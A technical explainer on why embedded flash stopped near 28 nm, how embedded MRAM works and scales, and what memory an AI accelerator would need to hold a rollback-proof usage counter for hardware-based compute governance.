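# Embedded nonvolatile memory at advanced logic nodes for AI chips

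## What must a memory do to hold a usage counter that cannot be rolled back?

Embedded nonvolatile memory keeps its contents without power and sits on the same die (piece of silicon) as the logic that uses it. Microcontrollers, bank cards and car electronics use it to store programs, keys and settings. The usual form is embedded flash, which stores each bit as charge trapped in a modified transistor. Foundries, which make chips designed by other firms, do not offer embedded flash on the processes used for AI accelerators, which are processors such as data-center GPUs and TPUs built to train or run AI models.

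Most accelerator buyers do not miss embedded nonvolatile memory, but its absence is a problem for a family of AI governance proposals. Under these proposals, each accelerator would record its own use so that a regulator or treaty partner could check how much computing the owner had done. Because the owner may have good reason to falsify that record, protecting it takes a small memory that survives power loss and that nobody can set back to an earlier value.

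A process node is a generation of chip manufacturing, named by a nominal size such as 28 nm or 3 nm that no longer matches a physical dimension. At any node, the factory first makes the transistors, in the front end of line, and then the metal wiring above them, in the back end of line. Flash is built in the front end, and its scaling stopped near 28 nm. Most of the memories proposed to replace it are built among the wiring. A memory cell is rated for endurance, the number of writes it can survive, and retention, how long it keeps its value at a stated temperature.

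### Rollback and the monotonic counter

Suppose an accelerator writes its usage log to an ordinary solid-state drive in the same server. It signs each entry with a private key that never leaves the chip. Each entry also contains a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of the previous entry, so altering or removing an entry in the middle leaves a hash that no longer matches. On Monday the log has 400 entries, and the owner copies the drive. By Friday, after a training run the owner wants to hide, it has 900. The owner switches the server off and writes Monday's copy back. Every signature and hash in that copy is valid, and nothing in it shows that 500 entries are missing, because the chip wrote it before they existed.

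According to computer scientists Chockler and Gotsman, a secure enclave (a protected area of a processor) guards a program only while it runs. After power-off, an attacker can restore an older version of the program's stored state without detection, which is called a rollback attack.

The standard remedy is a monotonic counter, a stored number that can increase but never decrease. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (2025), a paper on cloud applications, describes how earlier systems use one. The device condenses its whole stored state into a digest, joins the current counter value to it, then hashes and signs the result. On a later read, it verifies the signature, checks that the counter value in the record matches the hardware counter, and only then authenticates the data against the digest. In the example above, the hardware counter is at 900 but Monday's copy contains 400. The owner cannot hide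 that mismatch without stealing the signing key or lowering the counter.

The log itself can therefore stay on a drive that the owner controls, and only the counter needs special protection. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) estimates that a description of the programs running on one accelerator would grow by about 10 kilobytes a second, or roughly 26 gigabytes a month, which is far more than any embedded memory holds.

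The counter cannot recover missing updates. An auditor who finds a gap of 500 learns that 500 updates are missing but not what they contained, so an agreement that relies on such logs has to treat the gap itself as a breach or assume the worst about the missing updates.

### What proposals for AI chips assume about memory

On-chip metering is still at the design stage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) surveys 20 hardware mechanisms and rates this one "requires R&D", meaning that it is technically plausible but lacks a working prototype. The designs differ considerably in how much persistent memory they assume is available.

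Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, describes a licensing scheme that a firmware update could add to chips already sold. A regulator signs licenses, small files that each allow one chip a certain number of clock cycles. The chip halts when the allowance runs out, and it accepts a new license only if the ID number is higher than any it has used before. The chip must retain that highest ID when it loses power, or a single license could be reused indefinitely. Petrie notes that signing the stored record stops crude edits but doesn't stop someone from reloading an old record. Petrie therefore suggests counting licenses in the chip's spare eFuses, which are bits that can be programmed only once and number perhaps in the tens or hundreds.

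The paper's example license allows 10¹⁵ clock cycles, which last just under six days at two billion cycles a second. A chip in constant use would go through about 315 of these licenses in five years, and a simple fuse counter uses one bit for each. With only tens of bits, the regulator would have to issue much larger licenses and would be less able to cut a chip off quickly. In this design, the chip also loses any unused allowance at power-off, because keeping it would require modifiable memory that outsiders cannot write to.

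It is hard to tell from public documents whether today's accelerators have suitable memory. NVIDIA's product brief for the H100 mentions rollback protection for firmware, and Petrie infers from this that there is secure nonvolatile memory somewhere in the product. But the brief attributes the protection to a "CEC device" that checks the GPU's firmware before the GPU is allowed to boot, so the memory may not be on the GPU die. It is also unclear how much of the memory is free.

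For chips without such memory, the same paper offers a fallback in which the chip generates a request containing random data at each boot and the regulator signs it. An old approval cannot match new random data, so the chip needs no memory of past licenses, but it does need a new signature from the regulator every time it starts. *ROTE*, a system for Intel's SGX enclaves, also relies on other machines. Several processors assist one another, so an attacker has to reset all of them to their initial state. This protection works less well in a data center where the suspected attacker owns every machine.

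A later design keeps almost no persistent state. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes thousands of small security blocks spread across the accelerator, each of which blocks an essential function unless it holds a current license. Every block powers on with an allowance of zero and requests a license against a fresh 128-bit random number. This works for an off-switch but not for a usage history, because after a reboot nothing in the block shows what the chip did before. The paper also sketches a variant without random numbers, which counts licenses in antifuses, bits that a high voltage sets permanently. Daily licenses over five years would take about 2,000 antifuses. The weak point is the high-voltage source outside the block, because an attacker who disables it may stop the count.

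Petrie and Aarne's scheme for hardware-enabled guarantees requires more. A small, auditable "guarantee processor" monitors the accelerator from inside an enclosure that resists or reveals tampering. The processor's listed features include enough nonvolatile memory for months of logs, plus "secure non-volatile memory to detect modifications of partially untrusted non-volatile memory". This matches the previous section's arrangement of a large untrusted log and a small trusted anchor, but the list doesn't specify the anchor's size or technology. Their worked example of counting operations across a cluster can work without the anchor, because each session starts from a power cycle with a new ID and a count of zero, and the tally travels with the data it describes.

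*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) gives the most explicit treatment of the counter. It calls for counters that hold their state when the chip is off and names flash memory as "a likely candidate", but manufacturing rules out flash for a counter on the accelerator die.

### Requirements

The counter can be small. One increment a second for five years fits in 28 bits. A count of every operation an accelerator performs over the same period would fit in 79 bits, assuming it runs at full speed and performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations a second, the figure Petrie and Aarne use for an H100. That total can also sit in the signed log, with only the entry number in secure memory. Some designs store the digest as well. *Authenticated Key-Value Stores with Hardware Enclaves* (2019) periodically writes a hash of the whole dataset to the trusted counter,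 and a common hash is 256 bits long. These cases require tens to hundreds of bits, not counting spare copies.

How the value changes matters more. Blowing a fuse is physically irreversible, whereas flash, magnetic and resistive memory cells can be switched from zero to one and back. A counter built from these cells is monotonic only because the surrounding circuit has no command to decrease it and accepts updates only from an authenticated source. Its security therefore depends on that circuit and its keys as much as on the cell.

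The owner can cut the power at any time, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* warns that a deliberately timed outage can leave the stored value half-written or out of date. It suggests keeping the live count in ordinary fast memory and adding a capacitor with enough charge to copy the value to flash when the supply fails. It also suggests rounding the count up at each boot, so that an owner who cuts the power loses some allowance and never gains any.

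The order in which the device updates its counter and saves the matching record also matters, an issue that *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory* (2017) raises for servers. If the device increments the counter and then loses power before saving the record, the stored state is one step behind after the restart, as it would be after an attack. Saving the record first avoids this false alarm, but the device must then tolerate a log one step ahead of its counter, which allows an owner to crash it repeatedly at that point and keep whichever version of the entry they prefer. A workable design needs a recovery rule for this single step and a record of how often the device has used it.

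The memory must retain the count for the chip's working life at the temperature where the counter sits. If a cell loses its value by thermal escape over an energy barrier *E*, its expected retention time is proportional to exp(*E*/*kT*), where *k* is Boltzmann's constant and *T* the absolute temperature. With a barrier of one electronvolt, going from 85 °C to 105 °C cuts that time by a factor of about 5.5, so a cell rated for ten years at 85 °C would hold its value for less than two at 105 °C. A retention figure is therefore of little use without a temperature, especially for accelerators such as the NVIDIA B200, which gives off up to 1,200 watts.

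Finally, the memory must meet all the other requirements even against the chip's own users. Most chip security protects users from outsiders, but *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* points out that here the users could be the attackers. They hold the hardware for years and control its voltage and temperature. The threats Petrie and Aarne list include an attacker who images the chip with fault-analysis tools and resets its operation counter directly. Existing performance counters are much easier to defeat, because users can simply reset them. How strong the defense must be depends on the setting. Ansari argues for tamper-evident assurance, comparable to International Atomic Energy Agency inspections, instead of unbreakable hardware. By that standard, a counter may be physically alterable as long as altering it on many chips would leave traces an inspector could find.

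### The write budget

The endurance the memory needs depends almost entirely on how often the counter advances. Five years is a cautious estimate of an accelerator's lifetime; *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* assumes about three.

| One increment every | Increments in five years | Bits for a binary count | Writes per word, spread over 64 words |
|---|---|---|---|
| day | 1,800 | 11 | 29 |
| hour | 44,000 | 16 | 680 |
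| minute | 2.6 million | 22 | 41,000 |
| second | 158 million | 28 | 2.5 million |

A plain binary counter wears its cells unevenly. The lowest bit changes at every increment, the next bit at every second increment, and the one above that at every fourth. At one increment per second, the cell that holds the lowest bit changes all 158 million times, while the cell that holds the top bit changes once in the counter's life.

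The controller can spread the writes over a ring of words by putting each new value in the next word, so with 64 words each receives a sixty-fourth of the writes. At power-on, it reads all the words and takes the highest value whose error-check bits are valid. If a write is interrupted, the previous value is still intact in the neighboring word. The ring needs more space than a single word, at 2,560 bits for 64 words of 40 bits each, including the check bits. It also lets an attacker set the count back by one by destroying the newest word.

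The other option is to write to the memory less often. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms* suggests backing up the counter to flash every hour, with a capacitor to save the current value if the power fails between backups. *Trust Management as a Service* (2020) describes a system, PALÆMON, that advances its hardware counter at startup, before it accepts any requests, rather than at every update. An orderly shutdown then sets the database's version number to match the counter. After a crash the two don't match, so the system will not restart. This is safe, but it would be a harsh rule for a data center with thousands of accelerators and occasional power failures.

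Flash wear already limits counters in practice. Because of it, Intel restricts a trusted application on one of its platforms to 100 counter increments or resets per "epoch", a bounded period of use. An attacker could also cause wear deliberately. On the mailing list of Trusted Firmware, an open-source project for secure device software, a developer named Jeremy worried that an attacker could keep rebooting a device until the flash that stores its counters wore out and stuck at a constant value. The reply confirmed that this flash area is fixed and has no wear leveling. A usage counter therefore has to fail in a way that disadvantages the owner. A worn-out cell should stop the accelerator, or at least void its record, and should never freeze the count while the chip keeps computing.

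### Alternatives to rewritable memory in the package

Several existing parts could hold the count without any new memory technology. On-chip fuses are the simplest, but each works only once, so an hourly count would use up 44,000 of them. A security chip on the circuit board, such as a Trusted Platform Module, already provides monotonic counters. However, *CRISP* (2024), a paper on protected cloud storage, describes them as slow and rather short-lived, and the owner can reach the wires between the chip and the accelerator. *CRISP* rates replay-protected storage, which eMMC flash modules have included since version 4.4 of the standard, as much longer-lived and faster to respond, but it is also a separate part that an owner can unsolder and replace. Battery-backed state avoids wear but lasts only as long as the battery. Intel warns that removing the coin battery erases its counters unless they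 are stored in replay-protected flash.

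## Why did embedded flash stop near 28 nm?

Writing a flash cell takes roughly ten volts, as it did in the 1990s, but the logic beside it now runs on about one. That gap causes much of the difficulty of building flash at small nodes. But engineers have made working flash cells at smaller nodes than any foundry offers commercially, so the limit is also partly economic.

### How a flash cell works

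A transistor conducts between two terminals, the source and the drain, once the voltage on its gate passes a threshold. A flash cell uses a transistor with an extra layer, between the gate and the channel, that can hold electrons for years. Those electrons repel the ones in the channel, which raises the threshold. The cell stores a bit as a high or low threshold.

In a floating-gate cell, the extra layer is a piece of polysilicon with insulator on all sides. A control gate lies above it, and a thin "tunnel oxide" separates it from the silicon below. *Flash Memory Cells* (Pavan, Bez and colleagues, 1997) gives typical figures for the design Intel presented in 1988. To program a cell, the circuit grounds the source and puts about 12 volts on the control gate and 5 to 7 volts on the drain. Electrons speed up along the channel, and a few gain the 3.2 electronvolts needed to cross the oxide barrier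 into the floating gate. A pulse of 1 to 10 microseconds raises the threshold by about 3 volts.

The circuit erases a cell by grounding the control gate and putting about 12 volts on the source. This creates a field in the oxide strong enough for electrons to tunnel out, a quantum effect in which particles pass through a barrier they lack the energy to climb. Erasing a whole block takes between 100 milliseconds and a second. The circuit reads a cell by applying a gate voltage between the two thresholds and measuring the current, which is about 100 microamps for an erased cell and close to zero for a programmed one.

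Cells with slightly thinner oxide erase faster than their neighbors. A cell that loses too many electrons conducts even when the circuit has not selected it, which corrupts readings from other cells on the same wire. The split-gate cell solves this problem by adding a second gate beside the floating gate. Each gate controls its own stretch of the channel, and current flows only if both stretches are open.

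The best-known split-gate design is SuperFlash, which SST (Silicon Storage Technology, a subsidiary of the chipmaker Microchip) licenses to foundries. According to *A 512 KBytes Highly Reliable and High-Speed Embedded NOR Flash Memory* (2025), the third generation of SuperFlash has four gates: the floating gate, a select gate, a coupling gate that controls the floating gate's voltage, and an erase gate. During programming, electrons enter the floating gate from the side nearer the source, which wastes less current than the older method. During erasing, they tunnel into the erase gate. *A Robust Automotive Grade-0 Embedded Flash Technology* (Liu, 2024) lists 5 to 10 microseconds to program a word, 1 to 20 milliseconds to erase a sector and 8 to 20 nanoseconds to read.

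A charge-trap cell replaces the floating gate with a film of silicon nitride between two oxide layers, a stack called SONOS (silicon-oxide-nitride-oxide-silicon). Nitride doesn't conduct, so each electron stays in its own trap, and a defect in the oxide drains only the traps near it instead of the entire cell. *Embedded 28-nm Charge-Trap NVM Technology* (Kouznetsov, 2017) describes the version made by the chipmaker Cypress, which pairs the memory transistor with an ordinary select transistor. A positive gate voltage and a negative voltage on the silicon below pull electrons into the nitride. Reversing both voltages erases the cell, because positive charges (holes) then tunnel in (Infineon, *Embedded Flash IP Solutions*). To read the cell, the circuit turns on the select transistor and measures the current through the pair. The Japanese chipmaker Renesas uses a nitride film in a split-gate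 cell called SG-MONOS.

### The tunnel oxide

Logic transistors became faster partly because their gate insulators became thinner. A logic gate can leak a little because the power supply replaces the lost charge, but a floating gate is not connected to a supply, so the charge it leaks is not replaced.

A flash cell has to pass its charge in about a millisecond during a write and then hold it for ten years. Tunneling makes this possible because the current rises steeply with the electric field. In the data Pavan and colleagues show, it increases by about seven orders of magnitude between 7 and 10 million volts per centimeter. The cell can still tolerate very little leakage. Their floating gate has a capacitance of about one femtofarad, so a 3-volt shift corresponds to roughly 19,000 electrons, and they calculate that the cell must lose fewer than five a day.

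A thinner oxide would allow a lower write voltage. But every write damages the oxide slightly, and electrons can leak through the resulting defects at much weaker fields. Thin oxides have more defects to begin with. Pavan and colleagues give about 10 nm as the usual compromise. According to the 2013 international industry roadmap, published online by the Semiconductor Industry Association (2018), this conflict means that the oxide "scales very slowly, or not at all".

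Small memories are an exception. *Floating-Gate Nonvolatile Memory With Ultrathin 5-nm Tunnel Oxide*, a 2008 paper, reports good retention with gate oxides as thin as 4.8 nm, on ordinary logic processes from 250 nm down to 65 nm. The design stores each bit as the difference between two cells, and the paper recommends the method only for arrays with few bits. A large array is limited by the worst of its many millions of cells, while a small memory such as a usage counter has only a few thousand.

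Charge-trap cells have a similar problem. According to the roadmap, a simple SONOS cell needs an oxide only about 2 nm thick to erase quickly, and holes then leak through it when the cell is idle. That passage is about NAND, the dense flash used in solid-state drives. Cypress later reported more than ten years of retention at 110 °C for its 28 nm embedded cell, so the problem seems to have been solvable for embedded memory.

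### The write voltage

Ten million volts per centimeter is one volt per nanometer, so a 10 nm oxide needs about 10 volts across it. The control gate may need more, because only part of its voltage falls across the tunnel oxide. The roadmap requires that share to be at least 0.6, and at 0.6 the control gate would need about 17 volts. Designers often split the total between a positive and a negative supply. In one test on a 55 nm cell, *A 512 KBytes Highly Reliable and High-Speed Embedded NOR Flash Memory* used 9.6 volts on one gate and −8.5 volts on another. Programming with fast electrons instead of tunneling still needs high voltage, because the electrons have to gain 3.2 electronvolts.

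Cypress's 28 nm flash block has a main supply of about 1 volt and a second of 2.5 volts. Circuits called charge pumps must raise these to the write voltage, and the transistors that switch that voltage need thick gate oxides and enough length to avoid breaking down. According to Kouznetsov, Cypress has held its program and erase voltages constant since the 65 nm node, so these transistors gain little from a newer process.

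Vipin Tiwari of SST told Semiconductor Engineering in about 2017 that the flash cell shrank well down to 28 nm but the high-voltage transistors did not shrink in proportion. TechInsights' chip teardown, *NXP Semiconductors 30V4E0 TSMC 28 nm eFlash Memory Floorplan Analysis*, suggests how much this limits scaling. The memory cells occupy only about 53% of the flash block, so a new node that halved their area and left everything else unchanged would shrink the block by about a quarter.

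The pumps and high-voltage switches would take up a far larger share of a usage counter. At 0.05 square micrometers per cell, the 2,560-bit ring described earlier would cover only 128 square micrometers, or a square about 11 micrometers on a side, so these circuits would occupy most of the block.

### Extra steps among the transistors

Flash cells became harder to make in the front end, alongside the logic transistors, around 28 nm, when foundries adopted high-k metal gates. In the common "gate-last" sequence, the factory builds each logic transistor around a dummy gate of polysilicon, then polishes the wafer flat, removes the dummy and fills the space with metal. A floating-gate cell has one gate on top of another and is taller than the logic transistors, so the polishing would cut into it unless designers lower the cell or change the sequence.

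In *Scalable SONOS based embedded non-volatile memory technology*, Ramkumar, Prabhakar and Kapre identify random variation in the number of dopant atoms (impurities that set a transistor's threshold) as the main obstacle to shrinking Cypress's cell. High-temperature steps increase this variation by spreading the dopants toward the surface of the channel. Cypress reduced the doping near the surface, used heavier atoms such as indium deeper down, and limited the wafer's exposure to heat after the nitride stack was in place. It also made the high-k insulator part of the cell's top oxide and used the metal gate as the cell's control gate, so the cell shares some of the new logic steps.

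The usual measure of this extra work is the number of added masks. Each mask carries the pattern for one lithography step and brings further steps such as etching or implanting. Liu says third-generation SuperFlash adds 7 to 13 masks at 40 nm and above, and 10 to 18 at 28 nm and below. Sam Geha of Cypress gave similar ranges in *Embedded Flash Scaling Limits* (Semiconductor Engineering, 2018), with 8 to 13 at 40 nm and 9 to 18 at 28 nm. Cypress's own SONOS needs five added masks. A table by Eggleston (2016) of the foundry GlobalFoundries lists 12 added masks for flash and three for MRAM, which is built into the wiring.

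These counts are not strictly comparable because Liu's includes the high-voltage transistors as well as the cell, while other suppliers' may omit some supporting devices. Tiwari also argued that the number of masks is a poor guide to cost. Still, the factory applies every added mask to the entire wafer, however little flash the chip contains. An accelerator maker would therefore pay for the same extra steps to add a 2,560-bit counter as a microcontroller maker does to add several megabytes.

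### Fins

At about 16 nm, logic moved from flat transistors to FinFETs, in which the channel is an upright fin with the gate wrapped over it. A floating-gate cell on fins has to fit a tunnel oxide, a floating gate, a second insulator and a control gate into the gap between neighboring fins. The roadmap warned that this might rule out floating-gate cells on fins below 20 nm. It gives a thickness of about 10 nm for the second insulator in dense NAND flash. If the tunnel oxide were also 10 nm thick, the insulators on two facing fins would take up about 40 nm of the gap, not counting the floating and control gates.

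A nitride film takes much less room, but the fin's shape still concentrates the electric field at the top corners, so electrons enter the film unevenly there. Renesas dealt with this by programming its test cells in a series of small, increasing voltage steps. Semiconductor Engineering reported results from a December 2016 conference showing that the cells still held their data well at 150 °C after 250,000 write cycles.

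### Fewer electrons

A smaller floating gate holds fewer electrons, roughly in proportion to its area. If the cell in Pavan and colleagues' example had a tenth of the area, it would store about 1,900 electrons and could lose at most one every two days. In a doctoral thesis on very small flash cells, Miccoli (2013) describes how the arrival or loss of individual electrons starts to matter as their number falls, and how a single electron caught in the tunnel oxide can shift the threshold enough to disturb a reading. This limit also applies to charge-trap cells.

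At 28 nm, embedded flash was still far from this physical limit. By 2013, NAND makers were producing flat cells with a half-pitch (half the distance between repeating lines) of 16 nm. Node names can't be compared directly with that figure. TechInsights measured a minimum metal pitch of 90 nm, or a half-pitch of 45 nm, in the Renesas chip discussed below, which is made on TSMC's 28 nm process. At a 16 nm half-pitch, a NAND cell in the smallest layout covers about 0.001 square micrometers, roughly a fiftieth of the area of a 28 nm SuperFlash cell. NAND cells can be this small partly because NAND corrects many errors and reads whole pages at a time. That would be too slow for running a program directly from memory, but a usage counter could tolerate both.

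### Flash that works at 28 nm

Renesas showed that flash could share a die with 28 nm logic. *A 28 nm Embedded Split-Gate MONOS (SG-MONOS) Flash Macro for Automotive* (Noguchi, Kono and colleagues, 2016) presented the first 28 nm SG-MONOS memory blocks, for temperatures from −40 to 170 °C. One block, for frequently changed data, had a target of a million rewrites. *A 24-MB Embedded Flash System Based on 28-nm SG-MONOS* (Kanda, Kono and colleagues, 2019) described a 24-megabyte version alongside high-k metal gate logic.

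Embedded flash at 28 nm has been used in a commercial part. In *Renesas R7F702301BEBBA-C TSMC 28nm eFlash Memory Floorplan Analysis*, the teardown firm TechInsights found 8 megabytes of split-gate charge-trap flash on a die with high-k metal gate transistors. It identified the process as TSMC's 28 nm from the measured dimensions.

Floating-gate cells made the same transition. Microchip (2023) announced that SST's third-generation cell, which occupies less than 0.05 square micrometers and requires ten added masks, was in production on GlobalFoundries' 28 nm high-k metal gate process. A 34-megabit split-gate block presented at the 2024 International Memory Workshop appears to use the same platform. A fourth-generation cell followed at the Taiwanese foundry UMC, according to Microchip's *SST and UMC Announce Immediate Availability of 28nm SuperFlash® Gen 4* (2026). The cell passed automotive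 qualification, and a 32-megabit test block had no failed bits even without error correction.

| 28 nm flash | Write cycles | Retention | Added masks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cypress SONOS (Kouznetsov) | over 10,000 | over 10 years at 110 °C | 5 |
| Renesas SG-MONOS data block (Noguchi and colleagues) | 1 million | not stated | not stated |
| SST third generation at GlobalFoundries (Microchip; retention from Liu) | over 100,000 | 20 years at 125 °C | 10 |
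| SST fourth generation at UMC (Microchip) | over 100,000 | over 10 years at 125 °C | fewer than at other foundries |

Most of these figures come from the suppliers, and Liu's retention figure is for the third-generation cell in general, not GlobalFoundries' process. Even with those caveats, the ratings suggest that the SST and Renesas cells could store a usage count every hour for five years in a single word, or every minute if the writes were spread over the 64-word ring. A count every second would exceed all four ratings even with the ring. Flash erases a block at a time, so the ring would have to span at least two blocks to preserve the latest value in one while the controller erases the other.

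### The economic limit

Embedded flash is expensive at 28 nm, and few of the chips that need it would benefit from a smaller node. Jim Handy, an analyst at Objective Analysis, told Semiconductor Engineering that the highest-volume microcontrollers used old processes such as 90 nm and 130 nm. Fast processors on advanced nodes generally keep their code in a separate flash chip on the circuit board. A foundry that developed FinFET flash would therefore have to recover the cost from a small group of customers, mostly makers of high-end car controllers.

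Tiwari's comments from the same period fit this account. He said SST had done little research on a FinFET version because "there is no customer demand yet". He also expected a floating-gate cell to be hard to combine with fins and thought an alternative might be necessary, so lack of demand may not have been the only obstacle. A year later he pointed to the large cost difference between 28 nm and FinFET processes. He estimated that even if FinFET flash qualified by 2022, car microcontrollers using it would not appear until 2026.

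The market research firm Yole emphasizes economics more strongly. In StorageNewsletter's *Emerging NVMs Reaffirm Potential*, it describes an industry consensus that 28 or 22 nm could be the end of embedded flash "not because of scalability limitations but because of economic barriers". It gives a figure of about 40 masks at 28 nm. This is presumably the total for the process, since suppliers report adding between 5 and 18. If so, the ten masks at GlobalFoundries would be about a quarter of the total.

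Yole's distinction holds up better for nitride charge-trap cells than for floating gates. Floating-gate cells run out of space between fins, and more demand would not change that geometry. Working charge-trap cells have been built on fins, but no company has been willing to turn them into a qualified process.

### Could charge-trap cells go further?

Some flash engineers did not accept 28 nm as the limit. Ramkumar, Prabhakar and Kapre call SONOS a very strong option for all advanced nodes, although their own demonstration ends at 28 nm. The abstract of a talk in IEEE CAS's *Overview of Embedded Nonvolatile Memories for Automotive and IoT Applications* accepts that floating gates face a limit beyond 28 nm but argues that SONOS could move to FinFETs and to FD-SOI, which builds flat transistors in a thin silicon film over a buried insulator. Its evidence is computer simulation and measurements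 on conventional flat transistors, including retention of more than ten years at 150 °C. The measurements show that the SONOS nitride stack is durable but don't establish how it would behave on a fin.

Renesas's test cells are better evidence, and in 2017 the company followed them with a working FinFET memory array. A year later, Geha said of embedded flash below 28 nm, "You cannot integrate them with finFETs," which is hard to reconcile with Renesas's result. Geha worked for Cypress, as did Ramkumar and his co-authors, so views differed even within the company that supplied SONOS. But a working array is still far from a process that a foundry can offer customers. Semiconductor Engineering reported in 2018 that the Renesas technology would not appear until 2023, and no commercial FinFET part using it seems to have followed.

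The 22 nm node should have been an easier step because it is a shrunken 28 nm process with flat transistors. In *40nm & 22nm Embedded Charge Trap Flash for Automotive Applications* (2018), Danon, Kim and colleagues demonstrated a 22 nm cell more than 30% smaller than its 40 nm predecessor. Infineon, which has since acquired Cypress, still describes that cell only as "validated" at 22 nm and lists its SONOS flash as available down to 28 nm. SST's *SuperFlash® Technology Foundry Node Availability* table also ends at 28 nm, where it shows Samsung and TSMC in full production.

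By 2025, UMC's 22 nm customers could use resistive memory instead of flash. Design & Reuse's *Faraday Unveils FlashKit™-22RRAM* (2025) announces a design platform for it and advertises performance comparable to SST's flash. When UMC released its new 28 nm flash in January 2026, it aimed the announcement at car-chip makers still using 40 nm.

Foundries' embedded flash offerings stop near 28 nm, though flash at that node is still gaining new versions and customers. To bring it to the processes used for accelerators, a foundry would have to solve the voltage, space and process problems again for each new transistor shape. For car chips that needed a node smaller than 28 nm, SST itself suggested leaving the flash on an older process and putting it in the same package as a separate die.

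## How does embedded MRAM work, and how far has it scaled?

MRAM stores each bit as a direction of magnetization instead of a trapped charge, and the factory builds the cell in the wiring above the transistors. This has let MRAM scale well past the node where flash stopped. TSMC's 16 nm version passed automotive qualification in 2025, and Samsung presented working cells at 5 nm in June 2026. Foundries sell a type called STT-MRAM, in which a current through the cell sets the magnetization.

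### The magnetic tunnel junction

The storage element is a magnetic tunnel junction, which has two magnetic layers separated by a very thin insulator. All About Circuits' *MRAM Basics* lists the usual materials as a cobalt-iron-boron alloy for the magnetic layers and about 1 nm of magnesium oxide for the insulator. One magnetic layer, the reference layer, keeps the magnetic direction set during manufacturing. The other, the free layer, can be magnetized in the same direction (the parallel state) or the opposite direction (the antiparallel state), and both states are stable without power.

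To read the cell, the circuit puts a small voltage across the junction and measures the current that tunnels through the oxide. Each electron has a spin, which makes it a tiny magnet, and a magnetic metal has more states available for one spin direction than for the other. An electron keeps its spin as it tunnels, so it needs an empty state of the same spin on the far side. Such states are plentiful for most electrons in a parallel junction but scarcer in an antiparallel one, which typically has two to three times the resistance.

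MRAM gives a much weaker read signal than flash, because a programmed flash cell passes almost no current. Small variations in oxide thickness from cell to cell further narrow the gap between MRAM's two states. MRAM designs therefore typically run error correction on every read.

Writing sends a larger current along the same path. Electrons that cross the reference layer come out with their spins mostly aligned to its magnetization. They carry that angular momentum into the free layer, and a large enough current switches the free layer's magnetization to match. To write the opposite state, the circuit reverses the current. The reference layer then reflects electrons with opposing spin back into the free layer, and these switch it to the antiparallel state.

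The torque is zero when the two magnets line up exactly, so a write starts only after heat has tilted the free layer slightly. As a result, a small fraction of write pulses fail. A counter's controller can read the word back and try again if the write failed. MRAM also has no erase step, so the ring of words described earlier would not need to span two blocks, as it does in flash.

### Why the wiring is an easier place to build

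A standard MRAM cell has one transistor in the silicon and one junction between two metal layers above it. The factory deposits the junction after the transistors are complete, so the junction avoids the hottest steps in the process. No tall storage structure has to fit between fins or survive the polishing step that high-k metal gates require. Flash engineers had to redesign the storage cell for each new transistor shape, while MRAM engineers can keep roughly the same stack of films and connect it to a different transistor. According to All About Circuits, MRAM works with flat, FD-SOI and FinFET processes.

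An MRAM junction also switches at close to normal logic voltages, because electrons have to cross only about 1 nm of oxide. A small MRAM counter therefore doesn't need the ten-volt pumps and switches that would take up most of a small flash block. MRAM adds about three masks to the process, whereas All About Circuits gives 9 to 18 for flash at 28 nm.

Placing the junction in the wiring layers made scaling easier but created other problems. Heat from building the upper metal layers afterward can damage the magnets and the oxide. Etching the junction can throw metal back onto its sides and short-circuit the barrier. The transistor below must also supply the write current from a smaller area at each node. Samsung had to solve versions of these problems at both 8 nm and 5 nm.

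### How long a bit lasts

Heat constantly disturbs the free layer, and occasionally a disturbance is large enough to flip it. The average wait for a flip is

mean time to flip = *t*₀ × exp(*D*), where *D* = *E*/*kT*.

This is the earlier relation for thermal escape over an energy barrier *E*, with the same *k* and *T*. The new constant *t*₀, about one nanosecond, is roughly the interval between the free layer's attempts to cross the barrier.

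Ten years is about 3.2 × 10¹⁷ nanoseconds, and the natural logarithm of that number is 40.3, so a cell with *D* of about 40 has a mean time to flip of ten years. That is too short for a memory, because about 63% of such cells would flip at least once in the decade. Reducing the chance to one in a million requires a mean time a million times longer, which adds ln(10⁶), or 13.8, to *D* and brings it to about 54, a barrier only about a third higher.

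A larger memory needs a slightly higher *D*. For a one-in-a-million chance that any bit flips in the 2,560-bit ring, *D* has to be about 62. Error correction lowers the required *D* because it can repair a single flipped bit in a word.

Temperature affects *D* directly. Suppose a designer chooses a barrier of 1.67 electronvolts, which gives a *D* of 54 at 85 °C.

| Temperature | *D* | Chance that a given bit flips in ten years | Chance that at least one of 2,560 bits flips |
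|---|---|---|---|
| 85 °C | 54.1 | 1 in a million | 0.3% |
| 105 °C | 51.2 | 17 in a million | 4% |
| 125 °C | 48.7 | 230 in a million | 44% |
| 150 °C | 45.8 | 0.4% | nearly certain |

Real cells do somewhat worse than this because their magnets weaken as they warm, which lowers the energy barrier. An external magnetic field can also lower the barrier, which matters when the chip's owner is the suspected attacker. To get back to one flip in a million at 150 °C, the designer would need a barrier of about 1.97 electronvolts, 18% higher than before.

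### What a higher barrier costs

The write current has to push the free layer over the same barrier that protects it from heat. In a common simple model, the threshold current is

*I* = (4*e*/ħ) × (α/η) × *E*,

where *e* is the electron's charge, ħ is the reduced Planck constant, α measures how strongly the free layer resists the torque through friction-like damping, and η is the efficiency with which the current transfers spin. With illustrative values of 0.01 for α and 0.5 for η, the 1.67-electronvolt cell needs about 33 microamps and the 1.97-electronvolt cell about 38. Switching in a few nanoseconds takes considerably more than the threshold.

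A larger current needs a wider transistor, which makes the cell bigger. The larger current also puts more stress on the 1 nm oxide, which eventually breaks down. Retention, speed, endurance and cell size therefore trade off against one another, and a foundry can offer quite different memories on the same process. Moyer's *Renesas, TSMC Embed Fast MRAM* compares two designs from one circuits conference. Renesas designed its memory to store program code and achieved a record read time. TSMC tried to make MRAM behave more like SRAM, the fast volatile memory on processors, and used much shorter write pulses.

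Better materials can improve the trade-off by reducing α or raising η. Samsung's 14 nm process is the clearest example. *14nm FinFET Node Embedded MRAM Technology for Automotive Non-Volatile RAM Applications* reports a version meant to work as nonvolatile RAM, with endurance of 10¹² cycles, writes in 100 nanoseconds and ten years of retention at 150 °C. The equivalent 28 nm memory held its data only up to 89 °C. To keep *D* constant over that temperature range, the barrier must have risen by at least 17%, yet endurance stayed the same.

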